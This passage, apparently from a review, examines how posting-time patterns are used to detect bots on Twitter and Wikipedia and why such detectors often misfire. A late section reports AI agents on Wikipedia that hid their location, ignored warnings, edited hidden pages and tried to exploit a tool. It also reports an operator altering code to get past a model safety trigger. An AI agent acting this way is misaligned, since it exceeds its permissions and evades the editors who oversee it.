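The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, at 84.6% for two types and 75.8% for three. The 84.6% figure measures how well timing separates two groups of people, private individuals and company public relations staff. Only the 75.8% figure involves bots.

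Gaps were a weaker clue than time of day in both tests, and adding them to time of day improved the three-way result by only 2.5 percentage points. These overall percentages do not show which types of account the classifier confused. The method might still detect automation well if most of the errors were between personal and managed accounts, but if it often mistook corporate accounts for bots, it would be least reliable for judging organizations, which is where an outsider wants to use it.

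The bots in this study were also not especially regular as a group. The researchers found no dominant posting frequency in any of the three account types, and a power law described the long gaps between tweets for both bots and people, though with different slopes. They found a bot's next tweet harder to predict than a person's. This was partly because the method predicted each account from others of its type, and operators set bots up for different jobs, so bots differ from one another. Tavares and Faisal also suggested that some bots react to outside events such as news.

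*Bot or Not* (Radziwill and Benton, 2016), a smaller study, found bots that often tweeted in bursts. The researchers drew "time maps" of about 20 Twitter accounts, plotting each tweet by the gap before it and the gap after it. Evenly spaced tweets all land on one point, while the last tweet in a burst before a lull lands towards one corner. The maps of all the known bots had clear lines, caused by long lulls and rapid bursts, that were absent from the maps of spontaneous human accounts. One of the more human-looking maps belonged to a bot that posted only when somebody sent it a picture to turn into a quilt pattern. The researchers judged the maps by eye and knew whose they were, so the study does not measure how accurately time maps identify bots.

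### Scheduled people and bursty programs

The most striking low scores come from accounts run by paid staff. In 2018 and 2019 Twitter released the posts of accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that allegedly paid people to post propaganda. Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020), in *Russian trolls speaking Russian*, analyzed the 4.9 million posts in Russian, which came from 1,551 accounts. It was unclear how Twitter had identified the accounts, and the researchers assumed that they belonged to paid, centrally coordinated commentators.

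They calculated B for every account with at least 30 tweets in a year. They report that ordinary Twitter users score around 0.2 to 0.4, whereas at least 95% of the troll accounts scored below zero. The median for the troll accounts was −0.73 in 2014, −0.38 in 2015 and −0.36 in 2016. For the typical troll account, the CoV of the gaps between tweets was about 16% in 2014 and a little under 50% in the next two years.

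Scores like these are very hard to reach by hand. An account that posts 12 times a day and stops for eight hours every night cannot have a B below about −0.05, even if its daytime posts are spaced at equal intervals, because the nightly gap is much longer than the others. An account that posts that often and has a B of −0.73 must post through the night.

The lengths of the gaps are more direct evidence of software. In 2014 they clustered at multiples of three minutes, in 2015 around multiples of 20, and in 2016 and 2017 at multiples of 30, which suggests that many accounts shared the same tool and settings. If the gaps in 2015 had been random, about 20% would have fallen within a minute or two of a multiple of 20. About 47% of the accounts exceeded that share. But apparently automated posts rarely made up more than half of any account's posts. Vesselkov and colleagues concluded that the trolls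 were better described as semi-automated, with people either posting some of the time or changing the settings.

The Finnish organizations that Palosaari and colleagues studied are at the other end of the scale. Official accounts, the accounts of subdivisions and the personal accounts of executives and staff mostly had a B between 0.2 and 0.6, the range the researchers expected of people, and the differences between these groups were too small to matter. The researchers had thought that official accounts might look more random, because several employees share them, or more regular, because of a social media strategy, but they were if anything slightly burstier than the personal ones.

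The researchers inferred from these scores that people ran most of the accounts by hand, but B cannot settle that question. For example, the job described earlier posts on the hour from 08:00 to 22:00, so each day has 14 gaps of one hour and one of ten hours. The mean gap is 96 minutes, the standard deviation is about 135 minutes and B is 0.17. If the job also stops from Friday night until Monday morning, B rises to 0.50, in the upper part of the human range, although no one has touched the account all week. The long gaps dominate the calculation and hide the even spacing of the posts between them. An analyst could avoid this by calculating B only for gaps within the working day, which gives −1 for this job. The entropy test would probably also flag the job, since nearly every gap is the same.

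The troll accounts' low scores are more informative than the Finnish accounts' human-like scores, because an ordinary working life raises B and only something unusual keeps it low.

Fully automated accounts can also show high burstiness. In *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017) found more than 500,000 bots under common control that a spammer had registered in February and March 2012. The bots sent an average of 4.74 tweets each, nearly all within two minutes of the account's creation, and then never tweeted again. Most of the tweets contained links, many of them to a site that stole personal data.

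Echeverria and colleagues used "bursty" for accounts with at least three tweets in their first hour and none afterwards, a meaning unrelated to B. B would miss such a burst almost entirely. If an account posted five tweets, the four gaps between them would each be seconds long, and the years of silence that follow would not count because they do not fall between two tweets. Kim and Jo's loop would count that silence and give a score close to 1. The entropy test would not apply because these accounts have far fewer than 100 tweets.

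A single account that posts a few times and then stops would not look very suspicious. Some people sign up, try a few posts and lose interest, and Echeverria and colleagues found a small, steady number of users who had apparently done this. The bots stood out because hundreds of thousands of accounts did it within the same two months, from the same type of mobile website and with the same sort of content.

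Regular gaps can make a scheduler nearly certain, but they show only how the posts went out. The troll accounts' timing, for example, was most mechanical in 2014, the year of their largest campaign. On 17 July, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. In their first posts about the crash, the accounts reported that separatist fighters had shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane. Within about an hour and a half, after it had become clear that the plane was an airliner, some were repeating the separatists' claim that Ukraine was to blame. A campaign with three hashtags started the next morning and stopped abruptly the day after.

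A person presumably decided on that change of story, but Vesselkov and colleagues also found many accounts posting identical text, and many posts that joined two or three stock sentences, such as "what did you expect" and "do you agree with me". An employee could have pasted these sentences together to meet a quota, or a program could have picked them from a list, and the posts would have gone out at the same times either way.

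## Working sessions and the evidence from Wikipedia

In most of the Twitter studies, the researchers could not be sure which accounts were automated. Timing signals are easier to test on Wikipedia because bots there are supposed to identify themselves. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator needs approval for each task, must run the bot from a separate account and usually puts "bot" at the end of the account's name. Approved bots normally also get a "bot flag", a marker in the site's database. Every edit has a public timestamp, whether a volunteer is changing an article, joining a discussion, messaging another volunteer or asking administrators for help.

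The labels have gaps. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, tried to compile a full list of bots. They found that Wikipedia often removes the flag from inactive bots, that it kept no record of these removals until November 2011, and that some approved bots never had a flag. The database gave them 2,529 bot accounts in seven languages. Volunteer-maintained lists covering many more languages added 3,993. Some of these bots, such as ArticleGrinder, don't have "bot" in their names either.

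### Dividing an edit history into sessions

An analyst dividing an edit history into sessions has to decide how long a gap between edits ends a session. *Using Edit Sessions to Measure Participation in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) sets the limit at one hour. One editor in the data saved edits at 00:11, 00:20, 00:29 and 00:47 and saved no others in the hour before or after, so these four edits make up a session. The first and last are 36 minutes apart. To account for the time spent writing the first edit, Geiger and Halfaker add 430 seconds, the average gap between edits within a session, which gives a length of about 43 minutes.

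The one-hour limit began as an assumption. To check it, researchers measured the gap before each of about 820,000 edits by registered human editors and plotted the gaps on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling in length takes up the same width. The gaps formed three overlapping humps, of minutes, days and months. The first consists of gaps within sessions, the second of gaps between sessions, and the third probably of gaps left by people who stopped editing Wikipedia for a while and returned.

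Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, turned this into a general method. They fit a bell curve to each hump and set the threshold at the length where a gap is equally likely to fall within a session or between two. For edits to the English Wikipedia, the humps were centered on about two minutes, 12 hours and ten weeks, and the threshold was 80 minutes. It varied between activities:

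| Activity | Threshold in minutes |
|---|---|
| Playing League of Legends, an online game | 14 |
| Rating films on MovieLens | 33 |
| Reading Wikipedia on a desktop computer | 46 |
| Editing Wikipedia | 80 |
| Searching the web with AOL | 115 |
| Asking questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site | 335 |

Halfaker and colleagues recommend a one-hour cutoff for most purposes, and *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that this also suited people browsing Reddit. The extremes in the table are League of Legends and Stack Overflow. League of Legends takes about five minutes to match players, so the short gaps fall within a narrow range. Stack Overflow had no clear dip between short and long gaps, perhaps because a good question takes so long to write that few people post two in one sitting.

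*What's in a Session* (2010) rejects the approach altogether. In its records of web browsing, the number and length of sessions changed steadily with the chosen limit, and no limit stood out as natural. It therefore makes sense to repeat any analysis of sessions with several limits and check whether the result holds.

The same plots can reveal automated activity. Halfaker and colleagues noticed a spike at exactly 18 minutes in the gaps between page views on Wikipedia's mobile site. The spike came from a few users, whom the researchers removed from the data because they thought these users were probably automated.

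### Session length and pace

Most human sessions on Wikipedia are short. In Geiger and Halfaker's data, which ran from 2001 to April 2012, the median was 10 minutes and 83% of sessions lasted less than half an hour. One very long session does not prove automation, since the longest they describe, in December 2006, lasted nearly 21 hours and came from somebody who was editing articles, joining discussions and writing to other users. But under the one-hour rule, a program that edits every 50 minutes day and night never finishes its session, and no person could keep that up for a week. A program that edits every two hours would escape this check because each edit would count as a separate session. Isolated edits are not unusual among people, and made up 14% of the human total.

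Editing pace varies widely between people. In March 2012, the human account with the most edits made 43,997 in about 302 hours of sessions, or one every 25 seconds. Another made 1,231 edits in about 403 hours, or one every 20 minutes.

Those 403 hours average 13 hours a day over the month, which may overstate the work. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that someone who spends 30 seconds on an edit every half hour would seem to have worked all day. The method can also miss a great deal of effort. An editor who reads a book to check a source and then saves one correction gets credit for 430 seconds.

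### How people change during a session

A person's behavior may change over the course of a session, which would not be expected of a simple program. Pozzana and Ferrara (2020), in *Measuring Bot and Human Behavioral Dynamics*, tested this on two collections of tweets. The first had 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. Botometer scored about 380,000 of the accounts from 0 (human) to 1 (bot). The researchers treated the top 5%, those above 0.53, as bots and those below 0.4 as people, which gave about 19,000 bots and 290,000 people. The second collection had tweets from about 5,000 bots in three spam campaigns and 3,500 genuine accounts, all labeled by hand.

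They used a one-hour limit to separate the sessions and then studied only those with 20 to 25 posts, because people may behave differently in long sessions than in short ones. For each position in the session, from the first post to the twentieth, they calculated the share of posts that were retweets, the share of the remaining posts that were replies, the average number of other users mentioned and the average length of the text.

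People interacted more with other users as a session progressed. In the election data, the share of their posts that were retweets rose throughout the session, fastest over the first two or three posts. In both collections, the share that were replies rose quickly over the first five or six posts and then leveled off at about half, and mentions also increased. The bots showed no such trends. Text length was a less consistent signal, since people's posts got shorter in the election data but not in the hand-labeled collection.

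Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that people get tired, and that reposting or replying is easier than composing something new. They also suggest that people see more posts as the session goes on and so have more to react to. A bot wouldn't get tired, but the second explanation could apply to a program that reads and responds to other people's posts.

The researchers then trained classifiers to decide whether a bot or a person had written each hand-labeled tweet. One set used six features of the tweet, such as its length and whether it was a reply. A second set also used which session the tweet belonged to, its position there and the session's total length. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bot tweet as more bot-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give 50%. The session information raised the AUC from 83% to 97%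 for three of the four algorithms and from 80% to 84% for the fourth.

This is a large improvement, but it may not come from the changes in human behavior. The hand-labeled bots had unusual sessions, few of which contained between 10 and 50 tweets, so session length alone may have identified many of the bots. Pozzana and Ferrara added all three session features at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The trends are also averages over thousands of long sessions. Fewer than 1% of the sessions in either collection had 20 to 25 posts, so the method would rarely have enough data to judge a single account.

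The gaps between posts were less useful than the burstiness studies might suggest. Both groups had mostly short gaps and a few very long ones, and Pozzana and Ferrara note that the operators of sophisticated bots choose gaps that look human. Gaps of exactly 10, 15 or 30 minutes were unusually common in both groups, but much more so among the bots.

### Unlabeled bots and the ClueBot NG outages

*Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues* (2018) trained a classifier to find unlabeled bots on Wikidata, a database of facts that Wikipedia's language editions share. It achieved an AUC of 98.5%, but when bots are rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still flag many people as bots. The classifier scored 0.845 out of 1 on a tougher measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of suspects that really are bots as the detector tries to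 catch more of them. Both scores are for behavioral and other cues combined, so they don't show how well timing would work alone.

The same research found that unlabeled bots could seriously distort studies of human behavior, so the baselines for human editing hours described earlier may be distorted too.

An outage can also show what a bot does. ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from the English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments. They found that the time to revert, measured from a damaging edit to the edit that undid it, almost doubled while the bot was down.

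Most reverts by bots came within a minute of the damage, according to a review in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), and no other tool took over this early work during the outages. Human editors, some of them using software, removed the damage later, and the proportion of edits eventually reverted was the same as when the bot was running. The bot's absence was therefore obvious from the delays but hardly noticeable from the amount of vandalism that survived.

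The edit history already listed ClueBot NG's reverts under its name, so the outages mainly showed how much Wikipedia relied on it to revert edits quickly. Without those labels, the slowdown would still have suggested that a program had been making the fastest reverts.

### When a person approves every edit

Some people on Wikipedia edit as fast as bots. Tools such as Huggle and AutoWikiBrowser prepare similar edits in advance, so a person can save several a minute, or even one every few seconds. Wikipedians call this assisted editing.

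Geiger (2009), in *The Social Roles of Bots and Assisted Editing Programs*, collected all 12.35 million edits to the English Wikipedia between 4 February and 1 April 2009. He identified bots by their usernames and assisted edits by the traces editing tools leave in edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each change. Bots made 16.3% of the edits, compared with 3% to 5% in research from a few years earlier, and people using these tools made another 12.2%. An analyst judging only by speed would probably have mistaken many assisted edits for automated ones.

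The number of assisted edits stayed fairly constant from day to day, while the number of bot edits varied more. This was also surprising, since people see steady output as a sign of software, but many bots on Wikipedia run only when there is a particular job to do.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, fast assisted editing may count as operating a bot, even when a human makes the edits. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, decides unclear cases. Bots should generally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission. In a December 2020 discussion on the policy's talk page, one editor argued that the policy covers all bot-like editing, but that nothing forbids people from using a tool in a way that isn't bot-like.

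This is a practical rule, since a mistake repeated thousands of times is a nuisance whoever approved it. Timestamps can also limit how much attention a person could have paid to each edit, though they can't establish that a program made the decisions. A person who saves 20 edits a minute has an average of three seconds to consider each one. This limit doesn't hold if the editor checked the whole batch beforehand, or if several people share the account.

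The policy also lets operators adjust a bot's speed to the load on Wikipedia's servers, so that it edits faster in quiet periods and leaves capacity for other users in busy ones. Such a bot would tend to be busiest when most human editors are asleep, so its activity profile would look very unlike a person's.

Recording the use of software directly is better where possible. *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata* (Wang, Ahamed and Matthews, 2026) studied the tags that Wikipedia attaches to edits to show which tools were used. Many tags fell between manual and fully automated editing. Even these labels were sometimes unreliable. People had been the first to use several tags that the researchers had classified as exclusive to bots, and most edits made with generative AI had no tag to identify them.

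### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

Wikipedia's response to AI has focused on the text. A rule announced in March 2026 forbids editors to create or edit articles with text from language models, except to polish their own writing or help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026). In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that the site did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026).

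Some editors thought the rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others objected that an agent can cause concern without editing quickly or in large volumes. The case of TomWikiAssist supported this objection, because volunteers caught the agent by its writing rather than its editing speed. Editors soon had stronger evidence than timing could provide.

The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and one editor posted a string designed to trigger one of the model's safety features. The Wikipedian reports that the account then fell silent. It came back several days later to answer a question, and when another editor posted the string again, it kept writing and complained about how editors had treated it. An editor checked the project's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. An ordinary person would have no reason to stop writing after seeing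 the string, although someone pretending to be an agent might. The code change also revealed that a person was still managing the agent, which its edits alone did not show.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. Their evidence was again mostly about its text and conduct. It had edited a range of articles in the style of a language model, hidden its location behind household internet connections and ignored warnings.

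A larger case came to light in October, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unauthorized activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. The foundation had investigated whether OpenAI's agents had affected its sites as they had others. Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, reported the foundation's concern about the effect of such agents on its sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the agents had edited pages that ordinary readers would not see and had tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Their heavy traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May, about five months before the public learned the traffic's likely source.

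### Bots that seemed to fight

An edit history can mislead even when every bot is labelled and every timestamp is correct. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* describes research that treated one bot undoing another's edit as a sign of conflict. According to the article, bots had fewer such conflicts than people, but theirs lasted longer and started later, with the first revert coming a month after the original edit on average.

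Geiger and Halfaker (2017) show how easily this interpretation can go wrong. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia, or about five a minute. By the earlier definition, this was the most aggressive attack by one bot on others ever recorded.

Addbot was removing redundant links. Articles used to contain their own links to the same article in other languages, and dozens of bots kept these links up to date. Wikidata then began storing them centrally, so the old links were no longer needed. Addbot's operator asked the Bot Approvals Group on 14 February for permission to remove them, and the group approved the plan after discussing it. The request is public, so anyone can look up what the bot was for and who was responsible. If a company did a similar cleanup, outsiders might see only the timestamps.

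Geiger and Halfaker then collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016. For articles, the median delay before the revert was 62 days overall and 138 days in English. A real dispute between two bots would usually lead to quick, repeated reverts, but they found only a handful of cases in which two bots had reverted each other more than twice in the same article. The timing suggested that most of the supposed fights were not real disputes. Timing alone could not establish the cause of a revert, because a bot may undo an old edit after a change in policy, a move to a new database or a disagreement between operators.

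GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* reports that AvicBot made about 6,000 edits and reverted nearly all of them itself. Anyone who treated each revert as a conflict would count thousands of conflicts involving only one bot.

Geiger and Halfaker could not find a general way to separate conflict from routine work using only each edit's metadata. They read individual cases to learn what the bots were doing and looked for phrases in the edit summaries that identified each kind of task. They then sorted the remaining cases by these phrases, checked random samples by hand and went back to the cases they still could not explain.

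## How often timing evidence misleads

Chu and colleagues tested their Twitter classifier on equal numbers of people, bots and semi-automated accounts, and Tavares and Faisal's three groups were also similar in size. In ordinary use, automated cases are usually a minority, so a larger share of positive results will be false even if the test's error rates stay the same.

### The base-rate problem

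The base rate is the share of a population that is automated. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 organizations are automated (a base rate of 5%), and that a timing test flags 85% of them and 10% of the other 950. The test flags about 42 organizations correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

With b for the base rate, s for the share of automated cases caught and f for the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

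s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The table keeps s at 85% and changes the other two:

| Automated organizations in 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 425 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 10% | about 42 | 95 | 31% |
| 50 | 1% | about 42 | about 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | about 8 | about 10 | 46% |

The first row corresponds to a balanced test set. In the second row, the test still classifies about 90% of the organizations correctly, but labeling every organization human would be correct 95% of the time. Catching more of the automated organizations would hardly help. If the test found all 50 but still wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only 34% of its flags would be correct.

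Running the test again may not help, because the errors are systematic. A hospital with night shifts will look automated this month and next month for the same reason.

### The dispute over Botometer

The best-documented false positives come from the bot detector Botometer. It scores accounts from 0 to 1 using more than 1,000 features. Activity times are only one group of these features, so Botometer's record is indirect evidence about timing. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that version 4 had an AUC of 99% in tests.

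In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) examined version 3 of Botometer by collecting daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Almost half were easy cases because they belonged to members of the US Congress or the German parliament, or were openly declared bots. Botometer's makers had labeled the rest as people or bots. The AUC was 85%, compared with the 94% the makers had reported for their own data.

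Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the share Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter as a whole. They flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a threshold Keller and Klinger had used in a study of German political parties' followers. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and about 80% of the bots were missed. When the only humans were German politicians, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots and about 90% of the bots were missed. These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only 5% or 6% of the politicians. Most of the flagged accounts were still politicians, because there were almost six politicians for every bot and the tool detected only about a tenth of the bots.

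An account's result could also depend on the day it was checked. Over the three months, 27% of the openly declared bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly posted during the period. The researchers acknowledged that version 4 of Botometer performed better overall and addressed some of their criticism.

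In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that 9.9% of political parties' Twitter followers in 2017 were social bots, automated accounts that pose as people to influence opinion. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil classified 51.8% of the followers as bots. They then took 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts at regular intervals from a sorted list, read their posts, looked for unusual timing and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had only ever posted one tweet.

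Researchers obtained the list of nearly 198,000 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of the 121 they could check, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many of these belonged to doctors and health researchers. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job openings.

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the parties' followers was zero. Their sample supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible with up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, being bots. A well-disguised bot might also pass a check by hand. Even so, these results make the original estimates very hard to believe.

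They also argued that counting flagged accounts is a circular way to measure how common bots are, because the right threshold for flagging an account depends on how many bots there are. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of the parties' followers flagged as bots from 51.8% to 67%.

An analyst who knows the test's error rates can calculate the share of organizations that are automated from the share that are flagged. In the example of 1,000 organizations, the test flags 13.75%, although only 5% are automated. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate recovers the true figure: (13.75 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 5%. But if the false-positive rate were 12%, the same share of flags would mean that only 2.4% were automated. The analyst would therefore need to measure the error rates very accurately, and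 in the same population.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include developers of Botometer, reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that these critics tested one tool and condemned a whole field. They define a bot as a wholly or partly automated account, and object that Gallwitz and Kreil counted automated news-headline accounts as human. They also argue that public figures' accounts are a poor test because social media teams usually run them, and that platforms have removed harmful accounts after researchers detected them.

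The definition matters for organizations because their accounts often mix staff and software. But it can't explain the vaccine accounts, because 116 of the 121 showed no automation. The two sides are fairly close on the practical question. Cresci and colleagues call bot detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and advise researchers to check a sample of any detector's results by hand.

### Labels that contain the answer

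A detector can also seem more accurate than it is because of how researchers chose and labeled the accounts in its test set. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the public datasets used to train and compare Twitter bot detectors in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. One of the most popular datasets has 3,474 human accounts, taken from an earlier project on natural disasters, and 10,894 bots. Checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98% of them correctly.

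Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten collections and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each collection in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62% in seven of the ten tests. It was between 77% and 84% in the other three, probably because those collections shared accounts or methods with others.

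Cresci and colleagues object that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors trained on labeled examples, which were already known to generalize poorly, and left out detectors that look for groups of accounts with similar timing. They also argue that some bias is unavoidable, because bots with the same operator share peculiarities. But a detector that learns one operator's habits may still miss another operator's bots.

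A test of timing evidence can be circular when the labels are themselves based on timing. If researchers label every account that posts at four in the morning as a bot, then train a classifier on posting hours, it will score almost perfectly. It will also classify nurses on night shifts as bots, and the test will count these errors as correct because the labels contain the same mistake.

A collection called rtbust-2019 may have a similar problem, because its makers picked out the bots by their suspicious retweet timing. The best published classifier for this collection used the gaps between retweets and reached about 93% accuracy, while Hays and colleagues' simple rules, which had no access to those gaps, reached 71%. That difference may therefore overstate how useful timing is. Chu and colleagues' comparison of posting hours is more convincing because they had labeled the accounts mainly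 by reading the posts.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random samples of users make detectors look better than they are, and recommends testing them against genuine users who post as often as bots do. For organizations, the equivalent would be newspapers with night desks and companies with offices on several continents, which are harder to distinguish from bots than a small firm open from nine to five.

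### Short records and major events

During a major event, people can behave much more like bots than usual. *Broker Bots*, the 2014 Twitter study mentioned earlier, covered the Boston Marathon bombing, a tornado, a mass shooting, a cyclone and an ice storm. For each event, three people independently labeled the 200 accounts that posted about it most, and the study kept only accounts on which all three agreed.

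Over a full week of posts, a bot account and a human account differed in timing much as Zhang and Paxson's work would predict. But when the analysis used only posts about the event, the averages and standard deviations of the gaps between posts looked similar for bots and humans. They looked similar even though the instructions told labelers to look at the time between tweets, which should have favored timing as a clue.

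A classifier using account details, such as the number of followers and the software that sent each tweet, was 85.1% accurate. Adding timing features reduced its accuracy to 66.5%. A drop this large is surprising because a classifier can ignore features that don't help. The balanced data had at most 115 accounts of each type, so the classifier may have learned chance patterns. The result is good evidence that timing features didn't help in these conditions, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

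The people in the sample were also among the most prolific posters, and they were following a story that might last only hours or days. A company handling a product recall would look similar. Its staff might post all night for two days, and someone who collected posts from only those two days would find no gap for sleep.

### Bots that change

Even a fair test covers only the bots that existed when researchers collected its data. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a published collection are usually a few years older than the publication, and that gathering new ones has become much harder since Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. They also report that AI-driven bots evade current detectors.

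Bots are too varied to share a single timing profile. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,389 Reddit bots into 18 types, using features that included how evenly each bot posted over the day, its average gap between posts and how much its response time varied. Some bots posted only when a user called them, while others moderated discussions or specialized in a topic. The researchers identified bots from users' "good bot" and "bad bot" votes and kept only accounts with at least ten votes. Covert bots tend to disappear before they collect that many, so the real variety is probably greater.

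Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, say that bots driven by language models adapt their behavior over time, violating older detectors' assumption that behavior stays steady. Yet their detector still relies partly on regularity. It turns each account's history into a string of letters for original posts, retweets and replies, then measures how much the string can be compressed, since repetitive strings compress well. This captures the order of an account's actions but not when they happened or how far apart.

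TRACE-Bot was 98.46% and 97.50% accurate on two collections of language-model bots, but it also used text and profile information, so these figures don't show that timing still works. One collection came from a simulation, and the other combined language-model bots with human accounts from several older collections. As with the earthquake tweets, a classifier might partly be learning where the accounts came from.

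A detector's accuracy can fall and recover over time rather than decline steadily. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tracked detectors of AI coding agents over 15 months, using commits, the saved changes to a program's code. Their accuracy rose and fell from month to month without any retraining. For one agent, GitHub's Copilot, accuracy dipped in the same months even for detectors trained on more recent data, so the commits in those months were probably harder to classify. An estimate of how much work agents do could therefore change while the real amount stayed the same. A fixed timing test used to track automation among organizations from year to year could mislead in the same way.

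### Accounts that act together

Comparing accounts with one another can provide stronger evidence than studying each alone. *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities* (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017) describes DeBot, a program that searched Twitter for accounts acting almost perfectly in sync. It recorded tweets, retweets and deletions to the millisecond and looked for groups of accounts whose records had a correlation above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. It needed no labeled examples and did not depend on the language of the posts. Between August 2015 and February 2017, it flagged about 700,000 accounts.

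The case for DeBot rests on how unlikely such matches are by chance. Let q be the probability that one user happens to act when another does. If users act independently, the probability of n matches in a row is qⁿ. Among N users, the probability that at least one pair matches by accident is

p = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − 2qⁿ) … (1 − Nqⁿ)

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem. Among 23 people, a shared birthday is more likely than not because they form 253 pairs. Chavoshi and colleagues assumed a billion users, who form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and values of q from 0.10 to 0.25. At q = 0.25, the probability that at least one pair of Twitter users would match on 30 posts in an hour by chance is 35%. For 40 posts, it is about one in 2.4 million, so they treated 40 matches as enough to call both accounts bots.

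The result depends heavily on q. If q were 0.4 rather than 0.25, about 60 pairs of users would reach 40 matches by chance. The assumption that users act independently is even harder to defend, because people watch the same football game and react to the same goal. In *Mining Temporal Activity Patterns On Social Media* (2018), Chavoshi acknowledged that people's behavior also has patterns because they follow daily cycles. Shared routines could hardly produce 40 matches at almost the same instant, but the formula's tiny probability applies only to people whose activity isn't influenced by each other or the news.

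In April 2016, during one of its busiest periods, DeBot flagged about 12,000 accounts in two days, most of them supporting three pop groups in an award for the best fans. Chavoshi and colleagues suggested that somebody had used bots to promote the groups or to vote. That is plausible, but thousands of excited fans posting the same hashtags at the same time would also be far from independent of one another.

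The researchers did not establish how many of the 700,000 accounts were bots. They trained a classifier to separate DeBot's bots from 7,000 ordinary accounts, and it was about 82% accurate. But they had chosen the ordinary accounts partly because DeBot had not flagged them as suspicious. As they explained, the test relied on DeBot's labels and measured how much the two groups differed.

Some individual cases are much clearer. One account that copied the president of Venezuela repeatedly posted at intervals of about half a second, in synchrony with at least 50 others. Two accounts that supported Turkey's governing party were not synchronized overall, but they deleted old tweets at the same moments. Chavoshi and colleagues suspected that paid commentators ran several accounts each and used software to delete posts. If so, the synchronized deletions are evidence of shared software, but people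 may still have written the tweets. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* likewise treats simultaneous peaks as a sign of either automated scheduling or coordinated human trolls.

Deletions can also make the surviving record look normal. Over two hours, the bots DeBot detected posted an average of 13.8 tweets and deleted 9.4, while ordinary accounts posted 5.1 and deleted 0.7. Both groups had a net gain of 4.4 tweets on average, so anyone who later counted the tweets still online would see no difference.

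Chavoshi and colleagues admitted that operators can easily evade detection methods based on synchrony. Adding a different random delay to each account would be enough. DeBot still kept finding more than 1,000 new bots a day, perhaps because few operators had a reason to add such delays.

The method could in principle need far fewer posts for organizations, because there are fewer to compare. A thousand organizations form about half a million pairs, and at q = 0.25 only 13 matches in a row would bring the chance that any pair matches by accident below 1%. But two companies that use the same scheduling tool and post every hour on the hour would reach 13 matches within two working days, even if employees wrote every post.

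## What timing shows about AI agents

An AI agent's posts come from software by definition, so evidence of automation doesn't show whether a person directed a particular act. When an agent announces a new religion or insults a stranger, the idea may have come from the language model, or the operator may have asked for it.

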